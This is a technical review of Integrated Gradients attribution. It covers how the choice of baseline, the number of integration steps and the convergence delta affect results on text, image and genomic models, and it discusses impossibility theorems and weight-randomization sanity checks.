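For DistilBERT on SST-2, comprehensiveness was 0.248 for IG, 0.301 for Discretized IG and 0.389 for the new method. For BERT, it was 0.237 for IG and 0.293 for both of the other methods. The gains were smaller for a model that finds answers in a passage. At the start of the answer, IG scored 0.732 and the new method scored 0.742. The new method is also the slowest of the three because it searches for words at every point.

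### How much comes from the baseline and how much from the path

Uniform Discretized IG uses the mask token as its baseline, but the methods it is compared with used padding. On SST-2, Sinha Roy and Kundu's scores for plain IG match Sanyal and Ren's padding results to three decimal places. The comparison therefore changes both the baseline and the path at once.

Enguehard ran three methods with both tokens, so we can separate the two effects. The table averages comprehensiveness over three models and three datasets.

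| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Discretized IG | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Sequential IG | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Switching the baseline from padding to masks doubles plain IG's score. Discretized IG does better than plain IG in all nine combinations with padding and worse in all nine with masks. Enguehard takes this as evidence that the gaps between words matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought.

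Plain IG with a mask baseline also does better here than Uniform Discretized IG did in its own paper, in all six combinations that the two studies share. For DistilBERT on long reviews, plain IG scores 0.534 and Uniform Discretized IG scores 0.365. This comparison is rough because the studies used different samples and may have removed words differently, but it suggests that most of the newer method's gain came from the mask token.

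Comprehensiveness is a better guide here than the log-odds score that all three papers also report. Multiplying the gradient at the input by the input needs no baseline, so this method's test results shouldn't depend on one. But for BERT on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the method's log-odds score changed from −0.806 with padding to −0.438 with masks, while its comprehensiveness stayed at 0.143. The log-odds test probably replaced the removed words with whichever token served as the baseline, in which case changing the baseline would have changed the test as well as the attributions.

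Sequential IG hardly depends on the replacement token because it replaces only one word at a time and keeps the rest of the sentence. Its advantage over plain IG with padding also comes from a change of baseline, since each word's baseline is a nearly complete sentence. On this evidence, the choice of baseline matters far more for these classifiers than the choice of path.

### A comparison where the mask token came last

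The mask token isn't always the best baseline. Aghababaei and colleagues studied a RoBERTa model that rates a text's agency, or how strongly it conveys pursuing and achieving goals. They ran IG with 300 steps and four baselines on 4,735 texts. The texts were COVID-19 tweets, very short tweets, sentences from movie reviews, and sentences from stories about verbal aggression.

The zero, padding and mean baselines performed about equally well on two tests, one that removed the words with the largest scores and one that kept only those words. The mask baseline was consistently the worst on both. The differences were small but statistically significant.

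The researchers also looked at the model's output for each baseline. With masks, the output stayed fairly constant as texts got longer, but it was further from zero than with the zero vector. Padding and the mean embedding gave high outputs for long texts and were closest to zero only for texts of roughly 10 to 20 tokens. The researchers chose the zero vector for the rest of their work. Their results show that padding and zero can be different baselines, even though Enguehard describes the padding embedding as a vector of zeros.

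This conflicts with Enguehard's results, which include RoBERTa and in which masks raised IG's comprehensiveness from 0.227 to 0.405 on SST-2 and by even more on the other two datasets. However, the models had different tasks, and the studies tested the explanations differently. Aghababaei and colleagues ranked words by the absolute value of their scores, so a word that lowers the rating counts as much as one that raises it. Enguehard followed Sanyal and Ren's tests, which are used to check for words that support the predicted class. Neither study isolates the reason for the conflict, so a good result for the mask token on one model may not hold for another, even within the same family.

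Sequential IG also did worse in the newer study. With a zero baseline, it beat plain IG only on comprehensiveness for the very short tweets, where it took 4.66 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for plain IG. Longer texts often contain several words that express the same point. Removing any one of them changes the prediction little, so a method that tests words one at a time can miss them all.

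### Models without a trained "absent" token

Most current chatbots use autoregressive models, which learn only to predict the next token and usually have no mask token. For these models, Enguehard suggests using the padding token as the baseline, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest either the padding token or the zero vector. Many of these models have no padding token either, so users often pad with the end-of-text token, and the baseline becomes that token repeated.

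In August 2026, the company Guide Labs argued in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that no baseline of this kind is adequate. An autoregressive model always receives complete text up to the point of prediction, so it never learns to recognize a position that carries no information. Its output for zeros or padding therefore shows how it extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs rather than what it would output without the word.

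Guide Labs' model, Steerling-8B, is a masked diffusion model, which learns to restore hidden tokens. For each block of text, training picks a random probability between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. The model therefore trains on everything from intact blocks to completely hidden ones, so IG can use the mask token as a baseline that the model has learned to treat as missing text.

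This may also explain some of the trouble with masks in RoBERTa. Models of this family first trained on sentences with about 15% of the tokens hidden, so a sentence made entirely of masks was unlike their training data. Fine-tuning on complete sentences could further weaken the mask token's meaning.

In training, each position in Steerling-8B's input holds either the mask token or a real token. IG's intermediate points hold blends of the two, which the model was never trained on. Guide Labs therefore overstates the match with training when it describes the whole path as a series of states that the model was trained on. A path that revealed whole tokens one by one would avoid blends, but the scores would depend on the order. Averaging over every order would turn the method into Baseline Shapley.

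The zero vector has a further problem in many current models, including the LLaMA family. Before the first layer processes a token's vector $v$, it divides the vector by its size. For any scale $\alpha > 0$,

$$\frac{\alpha v}{\mathrm{size}(\alpha v)} = \frac{v}{\mathrm{size}(v)},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first layer's calculation therefore receives almost the same word at 5% of its length as at 100%. The unscaled vector also reaches later layers by a separate route, so shrinking it does have an effect, but the word doesn't fade out steadily as the path suggests. The 2017 argument about short vectors came from older kinds of network and carries less weight here.

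### Results on recent generative models

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues compared IG with other methods on six models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families. The models predicted the last word of a passage and translated German into English. To test each method, the researchers set the most influential tokens to zero and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct token, so more negative scores are better.

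For the LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters, IG scored −0.69 on passages, where lower scores are better. A simpler method, which multiplies the input by the gradient at the input, scored −1.12, and removing random tokens scored −0.23. Across the 12 combinations of model and task, the simpler method clearly beat IG in six and tied with it, to within 0.01, in five. IG did better only for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on translation (−1.34 against −1.17).

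IG's weak results may come partly from its baseline. Models of this kind are known to attend heavily to the first tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are, an effect called the attention sink. Liu and colleagues say this effect explains why one of their methods gave early tokens high scores. A baseline of zeros would erase those tokens, which could disturb the whole calculation. Keeping the first token fixed could reduce the problem.

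Besides the baseline, the number of points on the path may be a cause. Liu and colleagues used 20, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 for their translation model.

*GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer language models and vision-language models, is more favorable to IG. It found IG the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested. It gives a masked or zero embedding as examples of the baseline. Both studies compare IG with other methods, so they provide little evidence about which baseline suits a generative model best.

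*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026) compared IG scores with the effects of removing tokens from the written reasoning of Gemma-4-E4B-it and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The scores and removal effects agreed less well in a check that included every token, run on 10 responses per model, than in the main analysis. The researchers suspect that most tokens have scores so low that noise dominates them. If so, small differences between two baselines' rankings of these tokens would mean little.

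### Using a contrasting prompt as the baseline

A user can avoid special tokens by comparing the prompt with another real prompt. Suppose a model receives "Maria moved from Paris to Rome. She now lives in", and the output to explain is its score for "Italy" minus its score for "France", which equals 4.

One contrasting prompt swaps the cities: "Maria moved from Rome to Paris. She now lives in". Suppose its output is −4, which leaves a total of 8 to explain. Suppose also that changing the destination from Paris to Rome raises the output by 10, that changing the origin from Paris to Rome raises it by 2, and that the two effects add. Then the destination "Rome" scores 10 and the origin "Paris" scores −2.

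Another prompt with the same meaning keeps the cities in place and swaps the prepositions: "Maria moved to Paris from Rome. She now lives in". If its output is also −4, the total is again 8, but now only "from" and "to" differ.

| Contrasting prompt | "from" and "to" together | "Paris" | "Rome" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria moved from Rome to Paris" | 0 | −2 | 10 | 8 |
| "Maria moved to Paris from Rome" | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

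The two baselines are natural sentences with the same meaning and the same output, but they produce attributions for entirely different words. The model needs both the cities and the prepositions to determine where Maria lives. Each explanation covers only the words that its baseline changes.

If the two prompts differ in a single token, completeness means that IG attributes the whole difference in output to that token, and running the model on each prompt gives the same result. IG is useful only when several tokens differ and the user wants to divide the difference in output among them. The prompts must also have the same number of tokens, because IG pairs tokens by position.

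A real prompt is a familiar input, which matters more for some models than for others. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that altered texts were out-of-distribution for instruction-tuned models unless another model had written the replacements to read naturally. Models fine-tuned for a single task were less sensitive. Even when both prompts are natural, the inputs on the path between them may not be. Halfway between the first pair of prompts above, both city names become the same blend of Paris and Rome.

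*LIG* (2026) applies a similar contrast inside a model. Each layer of a transformer updates a token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, and LIG measures how much each token contributed. One of its baselines replaces every contributing vector with the vector of the token being updated. This shows what the other tokens added, but it always gives the updated token itself a contribution of zero. LIG therefore estimates that contribution separately, either from a run with a zero baseline or from the model's attention weights, and rescales the scores to keep the total correct.

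### DNA and RNA sequences

Genetic sequences have the same problem with a much smaller vocabulary. A network typically represents each position in a DNA sequence by four numbers, with a 1 for the letter that is present and a 0 for the other three. A baseline of four zeros represents no letter, while a baseline of 0.25 in each place represents an even mixture of the four letters.

Suppose a linear model has a weight of 3 for every letter at some position, so the choice of letter doesn't affect the output. With the zero baseline, the position scores 3. With the even mixture, the letter that is present scores 2.25 and the other three score −0.75 each, so the position's total is 0. The mixture is better for finding positions where the choice of letter matters, because scores from the zero baseline also include the effect of having any letter at all.

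Jha, Aicher and colleagues developed a version of IG in 2020 for models of splicing, the process by which cells cut and rejoin RNA. They replaced the straight line through the raw input with paths learned using nearest neighbors and autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and reconstruct it. Sanyal and Ren considered this approach for text but left it for future work because they expected the space of possible texts to be much harder to model.

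## Do completeness and a small convergence delta show that an attribution can be trusted?

Every IG result depends on a numerical approximation as well as on a baseline. Software can't read the gradient at infinitely many points, so it samples the path at a limited number of them. Completeness offers a way to check the result, because exact scores would sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, and finding that difference takes only two runs of the model. The convergence delta is the gap between the computed sum and this target:

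$$\delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \widetilde{\mathrm{IG}}_i(x) - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big),$$

where the tilde marks a computed score.

Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". They think it matters most when people use the model's output as a number, such as an insurance premium, not just to pick a label. They advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with its target and to use more steps if the two disagree. In their experience, 20 to 300 steps approximated the integral to within 5%, though their highly nonlinear translation model needed up to 1,000.

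### How Captum computes the delta

Captum's source code follows the formula above. It returns one delta per input and keeps the sign, so a positive delta means that the scores add up to more than they should. According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* reference page, the method returns the delta only on request and defaults to a baseline of zero and 50 sample points placed by the Gauss–Legendre rule.

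This rule spaces the points unevenly and gives each its own weight. With 50 points, it is exact if the gradient along the path is a polynomial of degree 99 or less. The 2017 paper used a simpler rule, the right-endpoint sum, which divides the path into equal steps and evaluates the gradient at the end of each. Captum also offers this sum, along with left-endpoint, midpoint and trapezoidal versions.

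The delta is meaningless under the Captum setting that returns average gradients without the factor $x_i - x'_i$, because the code still compares their sum with the change in output. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(2, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the average gradients are 0.5 and 1. They sum to 1.5 and the output changes by 2, so the delta is −0.5 even if the integration is exact.

### An ordinary error and a hidden one

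The same product shows how the delta normally behaves. The exact scores from a zero baseline are 1 and 1. With ten right-endpoint steps, the sample points are one tenth of the way to the input, two tenths, and so on up to the input itself. The positions average 0.55 instead of 0.5, so the scores are

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{IG}}_1 = 2 \times 0.55 = 1.1, \qquad \widetilde{\mathrm{IG}}_2 = 1 \times 1.1 = 1.1.$$

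The scores sum to 2.2, and the delta is 0.2. With $m$ steps, each score is $1 + 1/m$ and the delta is $2/m$, so 20 steps bring the sum within 5% of its target and 100 steps bring it within 1%. Here the delta is a good guide to the error in each score.

For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ at $(1, 1)$, again with a zero baseline, the exact scores are 1 and −1. A single right-endpoint step evaluates the gradient only at the input, where it is $(2, -2)$, so the computed scores are 2 and −2, twice the exact values. The delta is still exactly 0, because the computed scores sum to 0 and the output is 0 at both the input and the baseline.

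More steps improve the scores, but the delta stays at 0. The scores are 1.5 and −1.5 with two steps, and 1.25 and −1.25 with four. Because the delta is already 0 after one step, a user who followed the 2017 advice literally would stop there.

Captum's default rule would get both examples right, since the gradients change linearly along the path. But for any model of the form $g(x_1) - g(x_2)$, if the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their errors are equal and opposite under every sampling rule, so they cancel in the convergence delta. This could happen in a network that compares two sensors whenever the sensors give the same reading.

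### What a large delta does show

Write $e_i$ for the error in feature $i$'s score. Since the exact scores sum to the target, the delta is the sum of these errors, $\delta = e_1 + \dots + e_n$. The errors can cancel, so the delta can be small even when individual errors are large. The absolute values of the errors must sum to at least $|\delta|$, so a delta of 0.2 means that the scores are off by at least 0.2 in total, but it doesn't show whether the error is in one feature's score or spread across all of them.

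If the delta doesn't shrink as the number of steps grows, the model's output may have a jump. Suppose a model outputs 0 up to $x = 0.5$ and 1 after that. Its gradient is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so IG gives $x$ a score of 0 at almost any number of steps and the delta stays at −1. Networks that round their inputs can have the same problem. The proof of completeness doesn't cover such models, which need a different method.

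A delta also needs a scale, and its size is usually divided by $|F(x) - F(x')|$. This ratio becomes unreliable when the model gives nearly the same output for the input and the baseline. In the climate experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues, the total was 15.4 °C with a zero baseline and −0.3 °C with the 2025 map. A delta of 0.03 °C would be 0.2% of the first total and 10% of the second.

When the total is small because large scores cancel, it is better to compare the delta with the sum of the scores' absolute values. If two features score 50 and −49, a delta of 0.5 is half of the total but only about 0.5% of that sum. A delta can change a ranking if it is large compared with the gaps between scores. The average token in a 500-token text gets 0.2% of the total, so a delta of 5% of the total is 25 times the average score. If much of that error fell on one token, the token could move from the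 middle of the ranking to the top.

### Why the delta can't compare baselines

The convergence delta measures only how closely the attribution scores sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. Changing the baseline can change both the scores and that difference. With exact integration, the delta is zero for every baseline, including the three zero-output baselines for $x_1x_2$, which each gave different attributions.

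When integration is inexact, a bad baseline can even have the smallest delta. For that product at $(2, 1)$, ten right-endpoint steps give a delta of 0.2 from $(0, 0)$, 0.1 from $(1, 0)$ and 0 from $(0, 1)$. The last delta is the smallest because the baseline already contains the actual value of $x_2$, which also means that $x_2$ gets no credit. Baselines closer to the input tend to give smaller deltas because there is less to integrate. Using the input as its own baseline gives a delta of zero and a score of zero for every feature.

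The convergence delta is also not a fair way to compare methods. By design, TIMING does not satisfy completeness, so its scores would not sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline even if there were no numerical error.

### Measuring the error against exact scores

To find out how much error a small delta hides in practice, researchers need the exact scores. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to compute them for networks that are piecewise linear, such as those built from ReLUs and linear layers. Along a straight line, the gradient of such a network stays constant until some ReLU switches on or off. Their method finds all the switching points:

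1. For each ReLU in the first layer, solve for the position on the path where its argument crosses zero. These positions cut the path into pieces.
2. Cut each piece further in the same way for the next layer, and continue through the network.
3. Compute the gradient once in the middle of each final piece.
4. Multiply it by the change in each feature over that piece, and add up the results.

The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ from the first section has one switching point, at $x = 1$. On the path from 0 to 2, the pieces before and after this point contribute $1 \times 1$ and $0 \times 1$, so one gradient from each piece is enough to compute the exact score of 1.

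Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this to three image classifiers trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, with a black baseline. For each test image, they also ran ordinary IG with enough samples for the scores to sum to about the right total, as the 2017 paper recommends. They then measured how far these scores were from the exact ones. In a second experiment, they counted the samples needed to get within 5% of the exact scores.

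| Network | Error when the sum roughly matched | Samples for 5% error, left-endpoint rule | Samples for 5% error, trapezoidal rule | Gradients needed for exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 137 | 92 | 2,583 |
| Medium | 24% | 150 | 92 | 3,579 |
| Large | 45% | 269 | 223 | 14,065 |

This is the most direct evidence against relying on the delta. The scores were off by a quarter to almost a half on average, even though their sum was about right. A few hundred points were usually enough for 5% accuracy, so the problem was the rule for when to stop sampling. (The averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 points.)

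The sum of the scores can be close to its target by chance, and so can the scores themselves. Sotoudeh and Thakur found cases where five samples gave very accurate scores but four or six gave very poor ones. In the second experiment, they therefore counted a result as accurate only if it stayed within 5% when they added one to five more samples. They recommend measuring the true error on a test set before deployment and using it to choose the number of samples. They also recommend the trapezoidal rule, which averages the left- and right-endpoint sums, although it did worse than either sum for some images in every network.

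*SyReNN* (2021) describes a tool that computes exact IG the same way. Neither method extends directly to today's language models, because their attention layers use exponentials, which aren't piecewise linear.

### Step counts for language models

Without exact scores, studies of language models have to rely on the delta. In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) tracked it for two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa on three text-classification datasets, using 100 texts for each combination of model and dataset. They divided the size of the delta by the change in output. Following Tan, they used the baseline that made the model's prediction most uncertain.

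For the large BERT model on AG News, a set of news articles, about 60 of the 100 texts had errors within 5% by 100 steps, and 98 did by 1,000. In each of the 12 combinations, 95 to 100 texts reached that level within 1,000 steps. But a few texts still had errors above 700% at 5,000 steps.

The error didn't fall steadily either. For one text it was largest at 270 steps and smallest at 870. Makino and colleagues plotted the gradient along the path and found that it was near zero almost everywhere, with a large spike over a narrow range that the 270-step grid had missed. The right number of steps differs from text to text because the spikes have different positions and widths.

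In the texts that Makino and colleagues examined, the error from missing a spike fell mostly on a few words. They suggest that a word's gradient can swing up and then down, so that its true score is close to zero, while a coarse grid catches only one of the swings and makes the word appear to matter.

Two features of the study make its figures hard to interpret. It counts a text as coming within 5% the first time its error falls that low, but the error jumps around, so that first time may be one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's lucky guesses. The errors above 700% may look worse than they are if the model was almost as undecided about those texts as about the baseline, because the error is then divided by a number close to zero.

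Makino and colleagues also found that a plain equal-step sum consistently did better than Gauss–Legendre, Captum's default. Gauss–Legendre is extremely accurate for smooth curves, but a narrow spike is not smooth at the scale of the sampling. They recommend setting the number of steps separately for each text and doubling it until the error settles. The example $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ suggests watching the scores rather than the delta while doubling, because the delta never changes there even as the scores go from 2 to 1.5 to 1.25. Stable scores still don't prove accuracy, since two grids can miss the same spike.

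Larger models seem to vary in the same way. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine step counts from 100 to 1,500. The delta levelled off at around 500 steps for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models. It was more erratic for Qwen, for which the main experiments used 1,000 steps.

Using the same number of points on every path can waste computation when most paths are easy. *XU-RS* (2026) compares a prompt with 128 baselines, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. That takes 73,216 gradient evaluations, compared with 262,144 if every baseline used 2,048 points. Nobody ran the larger calculation, so the loss of accuracy, if any, is unknown. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Singhi and Swain, 2024) reduces the number of points needed by choosing better positions for them. It reports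 gains of up to 20% on a test that adds the top-ranked features back first, or up to a fourfold reduction in computation.

How accurate the scores need to be depends on what they are used for. Enguehard notes that extra steps shrink IG's delta on language models without improving its results on removal tests. These tests depend mainly on which words rank highest, and the ranking can stop changing well before the scores do.

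*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) found both patterns in one system. The system uses IG to identify important words when checking whether an attacker has altered a text to fool a classifier. The quality of the word ranking stopped improving after 25 steps, at 0.645 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The system's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, kept rising, from 0.803 with 10 steps to 0.839 with 100.

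Too few steps can also hide a finding. The main result in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) is a difference in how similar certain attributions are. With one step, the difference was 0.06 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.13), so it could have been zero. With two or three steps it was 0.10. With four or more it was between 0.26 and 0.31, clearly above zero.

### What exact scores leave unknown

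Suppose the software makes no numerical error, so completeness holds exactly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a user can then infer about the model. They consider how the output would change if one feature moved within some distance of its actual value. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or a hospital whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

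They conclude that, under fairly mild conditions, the scores can be no better than a guess. To see why, we can compare three small ReLU networks that each take a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1.

| Behavior near the input | Model, for $x \ge 0$ | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | IG score | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Flat | $2x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
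| Falling | $3x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Completeness forces the score to be 1 in every case, because the output goes from 0 to 1 and there is only one feature to credit. But increasing the feature further raises the output of the first model, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's.

Suppose a user has a rule, possibly random, for deciding from the score whether the output is rising or falling. When the score is 1, as it is for both the rising model and the falling one, the rule answers "falling" with some probability $p$. It is therefore right with probability $1 - p$ about the rising model and $p$ about the falling one. These add up to 1, the same total the user would get by flipping a coin without looking at the score. The theorem extends this result to models with many features and to any pair of local behaviors that the user wants to tell apart.

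It needs three conditions. The first is that the attribution method is complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues use "linear" more narrowly than the 2017 axiom does, to mean that when a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, both qualify. This condition extends the one-feature argument to one feature among thousands.

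The second condition is that the feature can vary around its actual value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a zero baseline nearly always does. Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem for continuous features and say that a similar proof would work for discrete features with more than a few values.

The third is that the model class includes functions that behave one way near the input and vary freely elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions, as the table shows, but linear models cannot.

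Conversely, models that behave identically near the input can have very different scores. A model can follow the line $x$ near the input and still output −4 at the baseline, which makes its score 5 instead of 1. A larger score therefore doesn't mean that the model is more responsive to the feature near the input.

Researchers draw conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measured result. A positive score also does not guarantee that raising a feature would raise the output.

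The theorem shows only that any given rule will fail on some networks, not that it will fail on most trained networks. A user who knew that a network's output always rose with blood pressure, for instance, would have ruled out the cases where the rule fails. Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived models. They show that complete and linear methods can also fail on average over randomly chosen polynomials, and they report failures in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets.

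The theorem is also consistent with the contrastive reading of IG. In all three rows of the table, a score of 1 correctly describes the change from 0 to 1. It is a poor guide only for someone who wants to know what would happen if the input changed from there, such as a doctor deciding whether to lower a patient's blood pressure.

Several methods can still answer that kind of question. If the model is linear, dividing each feature's score by its difference from the baseline gives that feature's weight, as long as the difference isn't zero. For a tiny change to the input of any smooth model, the plain gradient gives the right direction of the change in output, which IG may not, because its scores also depend on how the model behaves far from that input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. One extra run at 1.1 distinguishes the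 three models in the table. Repeated runs are practical for a few features and a few values, but not for every combination of 5,550 sensor readings, and the altered inputs have to be ones the model can handle sensibly.

### The case for attribution error

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) propose the convergence delta, which they call attribution error, as the main measure of an explanation's quality. They argue that comparing an attribution map with what people consider important assumes that people are right and that the network is good enough to agree with them. Removing features and observing the output, they add, destroys the relationships between features.

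They illustrate the second point with a couple who have a child. The child would not exist without both parents, so a removal test gives each parent all the credit. The product $x_1x_2$ with both values equal to 1 behaves the same way. Removing either feature lowers the output by 1, which makes 2 units of credit for an output of 1. IG with a zero baseline avoids this double counting because it satisfies completeness, and it gives each feature 0.5.

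Measuring attribution error requires no human judgement and no damaged inputs beyond those on the path. Cui and Fan conclude that a small enough error gives good reason to believe that the method is effective. If the map still looks wrong, the problem may be in the network. In *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (Cui and Fan, 2026), they again prefer attribution error to what they call flawed proxy metrics, and warn that a proxy metric stops being a good measure once researchers optimise for it.

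Cui and Fan tested the measure on 1,194 photographs, explaining the object detector DETR by assigning credit to features inside the network. ODAM, an existing method that reads the gradient at a single point, missed its target for the class probability by 0.98 on average. That is a real failure, and a removal test might not have exposed it. Their version of IG missed by 0.27 with features from an early part of the network and by 0.03 with features from a later part. Cui and Fan acknowledge that the two methods use different baselines, so their errors aren't strictly comparable.

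The measure does less well on the examples in this section. Cui and Fan point out that multiplying the gradient by the input is the same as IG with one right-endpoint step and a zero baseline, and they consider it bound to be less precise than IG with many steps. But this one-step calculation gives 2 and −2 for $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ with zero attribution error, so it is perfect by their measure. The problem also occurs beyond toy functions, in Sotoudeh and Thakur's image classifiers.

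Cui and Fan explained VGG, an image classifier, using features from five different depths. The average errors were all small, between 0.08 and 0.18 in the units of the network's raw class score, but the maps looked quite different. Cui and Fan consider all of the maps valid, since each divides the output among a different set of features. That view is consistent, but it means the error can't help a user choose among the maps. Where they recommend deeper features, they do so because those features capture the meaning of an image more fully, which the error doesn't measure.

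They treat the baseline in much the same way. They reject the 2017 advice that the model's output at the baseline should be near zero, and let the user pick any reasonable input, with an all-zero image as the natural default. Attribution error then measures how well the scores account for the difference in output between the input and the baseline, whether or not that baseline is a sensible comparison.

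An attribution can also score perfectly on this measure without explaining anything. Each wing recording has 5,550 readings, and dividing $F(x) - F(x')$ equally among them gives an attribution error of zero for every recording and every baseline, without computing a gradient. Cui and Fan could reply that the measure is meant only for methods that follow the gradient along a path. With that restriction, it is a check on the numerical integration, which is how the 2017 paper used it, but it can still miss errors that cancel.

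## What did sanity checks with random weights and shifted inputs find?

The convergence delta checks the arithmetic of an attribution. Other sanity checks change the network or the data and test whether the scores respond as expected. If researchers replace the learned weights with random ones, the scores should change, because the network can no longer do its task. If they shift the inputs and adjust the network to compensate, the scores should stay the same.

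### Replacing the learned weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran the best-known randomization tests. (A saliency map is a set of attributions drawn as a picture.) Their main test works down from the output of the network to its input:

1. Compute the attributions for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the attributions again.
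3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new attributions are to the original ones.

They also randomized one layer at a time while keeping the learned weights in the others. In a separate test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it correctly predicted more than 95% of those labels, which it could do only by memorizing them. They then compared its attributions on test images with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

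They used four measures of similarity. The first two are Spearman's rank correlation, computed once on the signed scores and once on their absolute values. It is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. When they compared IG maps with pure noise, all four measures were below 0.005, so values well above zero mean a real resemblance.

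Plain gradients passed these tests, and Guided Backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients, failed. IG's result depended on the measure. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the outline of a bird remained visible in the IG map after several stages of randomization. Absolute rank correlation, SSIM and the edge measure all reflected this resemblance, but signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Shuffling the labels also changed the signs of IG's scores but left the shapes of handwritten digits clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

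### Why the input's outline survives

Randomizing the weights changes the average gradients in the IG formula, but not the differences $x_i - x'_i$ that multiply them. For a linear model, the absolute score is $|w_i|\,|x_i - x'_i|$, so features far from the baseline tend to get large scores even with random weights.

Take the readings 1, 4, 12 and 0 with a zero baseline.

| Weights | Scores | Signed rank correlation with the learned scores | Absolute rank correlation |
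|---|---|---|---|
| Learned: 1, −1, 2, 2 | 1, −4, 24, 0 | | |
| Random: −2, 1, −1, −1 | −2, 4, −12, 0 | −1 | 1 |
| The same random weights with opposite signs: 2, −1, 1, 1 | 2, −4, 12, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The absolute scores always have the same order as the readings, so the absolute rank correlation is 1 for both sets of random weights. The signed correlation is −1 for one set and 1 for the other. Random weights normally come from a distribution symmetric around zero, so the two sets are equally likely and the signed correlation averages zero.

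The same reasoning applies to a neural network whose raw class score is a weighted sum of the values in its last hidden layer. Reversing the signs of those weights reverses the sign of every IG score. The average signed rank correlation is therefore zero once the top layer is random, even if every other layer keeps its learned weights. This explains why the signed correlation fell so early in the experiment. The average is zero for every baseline, so it can't be used to show that one baseline is better than another. The spread over many random draws is more informative. In the table, the average is zero even though each set of random scores has either the same order as the learned scores or exactly the reverse.

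Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied images by random vectors instead of gradients. The structure of the image still dominated the result, especially for images that were mostly zeros.

### How the baseline affects the test

Adebayo and colleagues' earlier paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that random and trained networks give similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of IG's inventors, replied that this was because the analysis ignored the signs of the scores and included pixels that score zero only because they match the baseline. After correcting for both, they found no correlation between IG's scores for the random and trained networks.

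Shared zeros can greatly raise the rank correlation between two sets of scores. Suppose an appliance uses power at only two of ten time steps, and the baseline is zero. A trained network gives those two steps scores of 3 and 5, and a random network gives them 5 and 3. The rank correlation is −1 over the two active steps but 0.98 over all ten, because both networks give the other eight steps a score of zero.

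Changing the baseline can therefore change the test result without improving the explanation. In the four-reading example, suppose valid readings run from 0 to 12 and the user switches to the maximum-distance baseline, which is 12, 12, 0, 12. The distances become −11, −8, 12 and −12. These are similar in size, so the weights have more influence on the order of the scores, and the absolute rank correlation drops from 1 to 0.33. By this measure the new baseline looks much better than the zero baseline, although it is a distorted copy of the input.

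This matters for GANMEX, which generates a realistic example of another class as the baseline. Shih, Tien and Karnin ran the layer-by-layer test on images with different baselines and reported better results with GANMEX baselines than with existing ones. That is plausible, because a realistic counterfactual matches the input in many places, so the distances between input and baseline no longer trace the whole object. But the new distances alone could explain the lower similarity, so this result isn't enough to show that the scores describe the network more accurately.

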